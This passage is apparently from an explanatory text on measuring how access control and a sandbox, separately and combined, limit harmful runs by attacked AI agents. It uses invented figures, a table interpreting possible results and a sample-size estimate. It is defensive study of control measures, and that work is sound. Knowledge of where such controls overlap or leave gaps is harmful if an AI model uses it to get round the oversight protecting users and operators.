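Access control halves the harm, and the sandbox cuts it to a quarter. If the two work independently, the combination should leave 40 × ½ × ¼ = 5 harmful runs, as it does here. Other results would mean something different:

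| Harmful runs with both (invented) | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Each control stops everything that the other misses |
| 5 | The controls work independently |
| 10 | Access control stops nothing that the sandbox misses |
| 16 | Combining the controls has created a new way to cause harm |

Even with 10 harmful runs, access control might be worth having for benefits that a study measuring only harm would miss. In the invented results, the combination completes 12 more tasks than the sandbox alone, because a policy can open one narrow route where the sandbox would have to close the network. The combination also needs only 15 approvals, compared with 65 when the separate figures are added together, because people don't need to approve actions that the sandbox already makes safe.

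The experiment would need about 430 different attacks in each configuration to distinguish 5 harmful runs per 100 from 10, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Singh and Srinivasa's larger set had 18 attacks. Using the same attacks in all four configurations could reduce the number needed.
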